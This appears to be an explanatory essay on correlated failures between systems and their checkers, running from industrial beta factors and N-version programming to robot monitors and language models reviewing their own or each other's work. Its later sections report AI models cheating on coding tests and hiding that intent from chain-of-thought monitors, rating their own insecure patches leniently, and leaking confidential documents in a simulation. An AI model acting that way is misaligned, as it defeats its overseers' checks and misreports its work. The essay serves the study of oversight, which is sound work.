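### What independence is worth

Suppose a doer fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions on which it has to act correctly, and its checker also fails once in 1,000. Harm gets through when both fail on the same demand. The general rule, which Rausand gives in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, is:

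$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{doer fails}) \times P(\text{checker fails} \mid \text{doer fails})$$

The last term is the checker's failure rate on the demands where the doer has failed. If the failures are independent, this equals the checker's usual failure rate, so both fail on $0.001 \times 0.001$ of demands, or one in a million.

Engineers often relax this assumption with the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) describe in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. The model splits each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable both components at once, and the rest strike each component separately. If each component fails with probability $p$, then:

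$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If β is 5%, the shared causes disable both components on $0.05 \times 0.001$ of demands, or 50 in a million. Each component also fails separately on $0.95 \times 0.001$ of demands, so separate failures happen together on $0.00095^2$ of demands, or about 0.9 in a million. In total, both components fail on about 51 in a million demands.

A checker that fails on one demand in 1,000 overall would miss about one in 20 of the doer's failures. That is about fifty times worse than if the two failed independently, though still about twenty times better than having no checker.

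Making both components ten times more reliable would make joint failures a hundred times rarer if the components failed independently, but only ten times rarer with a β of 5%. A second checker of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component. The money would be better spent on reducing β.

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to estimate β in practice. A 2013 industry handbook gave values of 5% to 7% for the main types of safety equipment. Estimates from the field data were 11% to 20%, with 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for gas detectors. At 15%, the joint failure rate in the example rises to about 151 in a million. The number of common-cause failures for a given type of equipment ranged from none at some installations to a great many at others, so a handbook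 average may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

### What the beta factor leaves out

The beta factor quantifies shared failures but does not explain them. Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which is why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which is why the same cause affected several components. Coupling factors include shared design, software, location and maintenance staff. Two pressure sensors may both miss a rise in pressure because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share, or because someone miscalibrated both. In the solvent factory, Ben's battery-powered thermometer and Ana's gauge could both read ten degrees low if one technician had calibrated them against the same faulty reference.

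Many such models also assume that the components are identical, which is rarely true of a doer and its checker. The models can hide differences in when components fail. Damp air in a room may eventually disable every gas detector in it, but the failures can be far apart in time, and regular testing might reveal the first one before the others occur.

Two components can fail together even when they share no broken part. If 1% of demands are hard, and each component fails at random on one in ten of the hard demands and never on the easy ones, then each fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Both fail on one in 100 of the hard demands, which is one in 10,000 of all demands. Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives one in a million, which is 100 times too low because both components are more likely to fail on the same demands.

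### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Redundancy works well for hardware that wears out, because two pumps seldom wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not carry over directly to software, whose failures come from faults in the design. Two copies of a program have the same faults. In N-version programming, several people each write their own version of the program and the computer takes the majority answer, in the hope that different people make different mistakes.

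John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in a 1984 experiment, which they published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

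Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared the 241 results that each program produced per input with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

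Some pairs were much worse than this average. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323 too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together on any of the million inputs. Many other pairs never failed together, so a designer could learn little about the pair in a particular machine from an average across all the programs.

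The shared faults were the programmers' own mistakes, not errors in the specification. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave similar answers, which fits the idea that joint failures cluster on hard demands.

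Using several versions still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, it would have made them several hundred times rarer. A beta factor of between 5% and 6% would give about the same 17-fold reduction.

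### The dispute over the experiment

The reply was to criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as a disciplined team would practise it. In their own experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

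Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not reported how often that happened. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A later experiment led by NASA tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and its researchers also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, had worked on that experiment.

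Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question. Their critics' broader claim, that stricter development would remove more of the shared faults, was reasonable, but nobody had tested it in a controlled comparison.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. If two programs give different wrong answers, comparing them at least reveals that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. Swedish railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed, so a disagreement was nearly as good as a right answer. An aircraft about to touch down needs the right answer because it can't safely stop.

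A million tests were enough to disprove independence for these programs, but proving it for safer programs is much harder. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. People have begun to generate many programs from one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), though language models can also make correlated errors.

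### Shared sensors, training data and networks

A machine and its checker can easily rely on the same evidence. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup it was meant to pick up. A checker that reads only the gripper's position detects that it closed, but the controller already has that information. A touch sensor in the fingers would give the checker some separate evidence.

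If a car's perception system and its fault detector share a camera, mud on the lens affects both. A second camera helps when mud covers one lens, but fog affects both cameras. Radar works much better than cameras in fog, so adding it provides more independence than adding a third or fourth camera.

Networks with separate sensors can still share training data. If that data has no pictures of overturned lorries, neither network will have learned to recognise one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared the mistakes of image-recognition networks with those of people. Networks of different designs tended to get the same pictures wrong, but their mistakes overlapped with people's little more than would be expected by chance. The study used laboratory images rather than road scenes, but the result suggests that a different kind of checker may add more protection than a second network.

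Components share most closely when they use a common trunk. Many perception systems save computing power by running one large network, the trunk, over the camera image and passing its output to several smaller networks called heads. One head might find vehicles and another lane markings. With little extra computation, a designer can add a head that estimates whether the others are making a mistake.

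If $T(x)$ is the trunk's output for image $x$, the vehicle head computes $h(T(x))$ and the fault detector computes $m(T(x))$. Suppose a white lorry is blocking the road under a bright sky, and the trunk turns that image into the same numbers as an empty road:

$$T(\text{lorry}) = T(\text{empty road}) \;\Rightarrow\; m(T(\text{lorry})) = m(T(\text{empty road}))$$

The fault detector must then give the same result for both images. It can't raise an alarm about the lorry without also raising one about every such empty road, and further training of that head won't change this. Real outputs will seldom match exactly, but if they are very close, the detector has little basis for telling the images apart.

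A shared trunk can still help detect faults, because an unfamiliar object may produce unusual numbers in it even when the vehicle head misreads them. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector, SAFE, on the internal signals of models that control robots, and it could predict failures even on tasks that were not in its training data. Such a detector will miss failures in which the doer's internal signals look normal.

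### Two monitors on one robot

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure in robots whose controllers had learned tasks by imitating demonstrations. Such a controller might plan 16 movements, carry out eight and then plan again, so each new plan overlaps with the end of the previous one.

One monitor measures how much the overlapping plans differ and adds up the differences during the task. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below. This catches erratic behaviour, such as a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. But the monitor uses only the controller's own plans, so it does not detect a controller that is consistently wrong. The other monitor is a vision-language model, an AI that can interpret images and text.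 It uses video of the robot, a description of the task and the time limit to assess whether the robot is failing.

The table gives the share of failed attempts that each monitor caught. The last column gives the calculated share that the pair would catch if their misses were independent.

| Task | Plan monitor | Video monitor | Either one | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 99.8% |
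| Closing a box, mostly lack of progress | 65% | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Covering an object with a cloth | 12% | 85% | 88% | 87% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 98% |

The plan monitor did worst when the robot had to cover an object. The controller tended to let go of the cloth too early while its successive plans remained consistent with one another. The video monitor caught most of these failures because it used different evidence.

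In every test, the two monitors together caught about as many failures as independent monitors would have. This is encouraging for designers who choose monitors with different weaknesses, but the tests were small. The real robot failed only ten times, and the two monitors never missed the same failure. The tests also did not include a blocked or faulty camera, which could have misled the controller and the video monitor together because the robot had only a single fixed camera.

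Agia and colleagues say in their summary that the pair detected 18% more failures than either monitor alone. In each of these tests, the gain over the better monitor was smaller, between one and ten percentage points. The pair also raised false alarms on 10% to 14% of successful attempts, which in the simulated tasks was more than either monitor raised alone. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents the same design.

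The video monitor's results also depended on choosing the right model for each task. GPT-4o worked best on the box task, but when the task was to cover an object with a cloth, it wrongly classified 95% of successful attempts as failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the cloth task but badly on the box task. Newer models may be more consistent, but a designer who picks the best model after seeing the results will overestimate how well it will do on a new task.

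GPT-4o's average response time of 14 seconds was another limit. That delay may be acceptable when a robot has put a cloth in the wrong place, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 280 metres in that time.

### Cars with a separate safety layer

Carmakers have started to pair learned driving models with conventional software. In January 2026, Nvidia presented such a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A learned end-to-end model does most of the driving while conventional software runs in parallel. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said an evaluator determines whether the learned model is reliable enough to use and otherwise switches to the conventional software. A human driver still supervises both.

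The two driving programs work in different ways, which should reduce the number of mistakes they share. But Nvidia has publicly described two sets of software, not two sets of sensors. The evaluator could also be a common weakness, because the conventional software cannot help if the evaluator wrongly accepts the learned model's output. The CLA's top rating from the crash-testing body Euro NCAP reflects how well the car protects people and how well its standard safety aids work, not how often the second program corrects the first.

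Waymo separates more of the hardware. Its safety report describes a second computer, backup steering and brakes, and independent collision-avoidance systems that monitor the road immediately ahead of and behind the car. Waymo's published crash rates cover the whole car, so they don't measure how much the backup systems contribute to safety.

Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Those simulations are closer to the evidence a buyer or regulator would want. A manufacturer could run such simulations on thousands of recorded near misses, with the safety layer on and off, and also count how often the layer braked unnecessarily.

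Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, relies most openly on components failing independently. Its design for driverless cars has two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. The planning software must also obey fixed rules, such as a minimum following distance calculated from both cars' speeds and braking. These rules can't correct a false measurement. If the perception systems measure the distance to the car in front as 60 metres when it is 30, the software may calculate the safe distance correctly and still follow too closely.

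In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye argued that a company with roughly independent perception systems needs much less test driving, because it can test each one separately and multiply the error rates. Suppose each of two systems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both systems will err in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 5% of each system's errors have a shared cause that makes both err (a beta factor of 5%), this will happen about once in 200,000 hours, 500 times as often.

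Butler and Finelli's argument implies that nobody can drive enough to confirm the first figure. But a company could check for a shared cause as large as the second. A hundred cars that each drive 20 hours a day would cover 200,000 hours in 100 days. If they went 300 days without a joint error, a beta factor of 5% would be unlikely. Mobileye has demonstrated cars that drive on cameras alone, but it does not appear to have published a count of joint errors.

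## Can an AI model check its own work?

Joint errors are much easier to count in language models than in cars, because a researcher can ask two models the same thousand questions in an afternoon. The results matter because AI developers now use language models to review code, approve actions and supervise other models, and the cheapest reviewer is often the model that did the work.

### Four ways to check one order

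Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent change medication orders. A six-year-old needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. Her record gives her weight as 44, in pounds, but the agent reads this as kilograms and orders 660 milligrams. She weighs 20 kilograms, so she should get 300.

The hospital could ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether its order is safe. But the agent's context (the text it is working from) already contains the line "44 kg × 15 = 660". The arithmetic is correct, so the agent might not notice that it misread the weight. The hospital could give the order and the record to a fresh copy of the model, which would not see that line. But the copy has the same training and might misread the weight in the same way. A model from another company would have different training, though probably on much of the same text. Or the hospital could use a fixed rule that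 blocks any dose above a limit.

| Who checks the order | Shares the agent's working | Shares its training | Shares the patient's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fresh copy of the model | No | Yes | Usually |
| A different model | No | Partly | Usually |
| A fixed rule or outside test | No | No | Depends on the design |

The rule's usefulness depends on the data it uses. If it divides the 660-milligram dose by a weight of 44 kilograms, it gets 15 milligrams per kilogram and passes the order, but if it caps the dose for any six-year-old at 400 milligrams, it blocks the order. Neither version would catch the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

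Most experiments on these arrangements use programming tasks, exam questions and puzzles, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen with prescriptions.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, a model wrote a patch to fix a software fault and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. It gave this rating either in the original conversation or in a new one, where the researchers presented the patch as if a user had sent it. Models tended to rate the same patch more favourably in the original conversation.

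The model's ratings were less useful when it rated a patch in the same conversation in which it wrote it. In one comparison, the model rated a working patch above a faulty one about 99% of the time when it did the rating in a new conversation. The figure fell to 92% when it rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which is a serious problem for a safety check.

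A model could be much more lenient when judging its own work. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch if it had just written the patch itself. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when asked in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help.

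Telling a model that it had written a patch changed its score little, usually by less than half a point out of ten. The bias came mainly from the patch appearing in the model's own side of the conversation. In the programming tests, the bias was also much weaker when the researchers put another model's patch there. A developer who tests a monitor on examples from other models could therefore overestimate how well it will monitor itself.

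The remedy is to copy the action and the conversation into a new context for review. This takes more compute because the model has to process the text again instead of reusing its earlier computation. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias after hours of real work is unknown.

A fresh copy of the model may still favour work that resembles its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 publicly downloadable models. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of answers the verifier accepts that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct.

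For example, suppose a model gets 70% of answers right and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers. If the checker also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 85% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 points. If it accepts the same share of right answers but 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only about 3 points.

Models gained most from a checker in a different model family and least from checking themselves. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports that model judges gave higher scores to models that behaved like them. This preference remained after the researchers accounted for some of those models being more accurate.

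### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to reconsider them without new information. A later experiment gives one reason and shows what has changed since.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a model's own unfinished reply or in a user's message. Fourteen models not specially trained to reason were, on average, 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. They often had the knowledge to correct it but continued without doing so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

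Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no gap. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which includes many examples of a mistake followed by a correction, while ordinary training data contains very few.

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, so it does not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a fresh copy of the model would have been little help with most of these mistakes, which were in mathematics and factual claims. The programming faults in Khullar's test were evidently easier to recognise.

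Newer models do much of their checking before they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. The newer models gained almost nothing from a further round of self-checking, probably because they had already overlooked any mistakes left in their answers.

Further review can still help when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles that required choosing true or false for each variable to make a long formula true. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked by putting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94% when it reviewed its answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, review removed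 about two-thirds of the errors.

The same study found much less benefit on other tasks. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In a word game, it replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Lu and colleagues also found that logic and mathematics are easier to check than factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. A model reviewing the child's order might therefore correct a multiplication error more reliably than a false belief about which drugs interact.

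Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 downloadable models answer questions and then revise their answers. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. If $A$ is the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is:

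$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

Suppose the hospital's agent gets 98% of orders right, and a review corrects 40% of wrong orders but spoils 1% of right ones. Out of 1,000 orders, the review corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils about 10 of the 980 right ones, leaving patients slightly worse off. If the agent got only 70% of orders right, the same review would correct 120 and spoil 7. So as the agent improves, its reviewer has to be more careful about changing orders.

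The hospital could let the reviewer flag orders but not rewrite them. The reviewer then couldn't make a correct order wrong, but pharmacists would have to deal with its false alarms.

### Is a different model a second opinion?

A model from another company can catch many errors that a fresh copy of the original model would miss, if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether hundreds of models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

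More recent models also tend to make the same errors as one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Based on these averages, a second judge would repeat roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes, far higher than the beta factors of 11% to 20% for oil and gas safety equipment. Using leading models from different companies also gave little protection, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three of Google's Gemini models.

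Some of this correlation may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong and all three judges are right, they appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key barely changed their estimate for weaker judges, but a few bad entries matter more for judges that are rarely wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an average error correlation across models from six companies of 0.43 with the original scoring and 0.21 after provisional rescoring. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 41 questions.

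Clinical cases are closer to the hospital's problem. *ClinEdge* (2026) describes seven AI systems that all missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray. On nine of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The benchmark consists of unusual cases, where a second opinion is most valuable, and the systems would probably fail together less often on routine ones.

Voting among models does not remove the mistakes they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

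A different model does usually add more than another copy. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different ones. A standard formula converts $n$ answers with an average correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent answers:

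$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers at the first correlation and about 1.7 at the second. Using different models helps, but much less than one would expect from the number of models.

A hospital could choose two models by how differently they behave rather than by brand name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much 38 models' writing had in common by compressing their texts together, then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, after correcting for chance. The score for shared wrong answers, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so the least similar pairs still failed together, but roughly half as much.

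Some pairs of models may do better. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although the other models tested had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Hossain and colleagues found substantial correlation among leading models on a different task, so the hospital would have to test any pair on its own prescriptions.

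### What the doer knows and the checker does not

An outside checker can also be wrong because it has less information than the agent or is less capable. For example, the agent may have read a note from that morning in which the child's doctor explains an unusually high dose. A checker that sees only the order would block a treatment the doctor intended. A weaker model might block it even if it had the note, because it cannot follow the doctor's reasoning.

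There is good evidence that a monitoring model catches more when it sees more of the other model's work. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught about 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions and answers, and about 95% when it could also read the chain of thought, the notes that a reasoning model writes as it works.

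The hospital could still use a separate checker instead of letting the agent check itself, and give that checker the agent's notes. GPT-4o was the weaker model and did well once it had the notes. Reading them would make the checker less independent, because it might accept the "44 kg" they contain, much as a nurse might after hearing a colleague's answer. To reduce this risk, the checker could work out the dose first and read the notes afterwards.

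A weak checker can misjudge a stronger model's work even when both have the same information. Kim and colleagues had one model act as the judge of others, using its own answers as the key. Each judge underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. The judges did not examine the other models' reasoning, and doing so might have changed some of their verdicts.

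The results from Hossain and colleagues roughly illustrate the trade-off. The downloadable models they tested as judges were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models (0.07). Suppose a leading model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong. Based on these averages, another leading model would flag about 32 of the 80 mistakes and about 32 of the 920 correct decisions. A downloadable model would flag about 44 of the mistakes and about 300 of the correct decisions.

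The weaker checker finds 12 more mistakes but also raises about 270 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile if a mistake could kill a patient, but not if the pharmacists learned to ignore the alarms.

Voting also gave mixed results. When the three leading models from different companies voted, they were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a group of 11 that included five downloadable models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate, and the group of 11 did better, with 71.3% right compared with 68.0% for the three.

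*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, said there had been little empirical study of modular designs, which divide a system's functions among separate components. Experiments since then have tested many pairs of solver and checker, mostly on fixed questions with known answers. These experiments reveal little about how a divided system would perform over months of real orders, especially once its developers start using the checker's verdicts to improve the agent.

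### Keeping the monitor out of training

A monitor can lose its value if a developer also uses it to train the model it monitors. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score includes the monitor's verdict, training rewards the model equally for acting more safely and for making errors that the monitor does not recognise.

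Suppose the hospital's agent makes 100 unsafe orders in every 10,000, and the monitor catches 80 of them. The developer then trains the agent to avoid the monitor's objections, which eliminates nine-tenths of the kind of error the monitor catches and none of the kind it misses. The agent now makes 28 unsafe orders in every 10,000, and the monitor catches 8. Alarms have fallen by 90%, but 20 unsafe orders still reach patients. The share of unsafe orders that the monitor catches has fallen from 80% to 29%.

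The agent makes fewer unsafe orders overall, and the developer might reasonably see fewer alarms as progress. But the developer can no longer learn much from the alarms about the errors that remain. If unrecognised errors also earn higher scores, for example because they save time, training could make them more common.

When Baker and colleagues added the monitor's verdict on the chain of thought to the reward, the model often continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention there, so the monitor could no longer detect much of the cheating. The chain of thought had been useful partly because the model wasn't rewarded for making it look harmless.

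In September 2026, OpenAI said that it does not show its automated graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The model therefore gets no direct reward for making its reasoning look harmless, which helps keep that reasoning useful as evidence for a monitor. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of its training. The policy does not protect a monitor that reads only actions and answers, because graders still score those.

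The hospital's supplier could apply the same principle by training the agent with one checker and reserving another for monitoring. The reserved checker should differ from the first, because an agent trained to satisfy one copy of a model would probably satisfy another copy too. The supplier would also have to limit how it uses the reserved checker's results. If it builds 20 versions of the agent and sells the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it is still selecting for errors that the checker misses, though less strongly than if it had trained the agent on the alarms.
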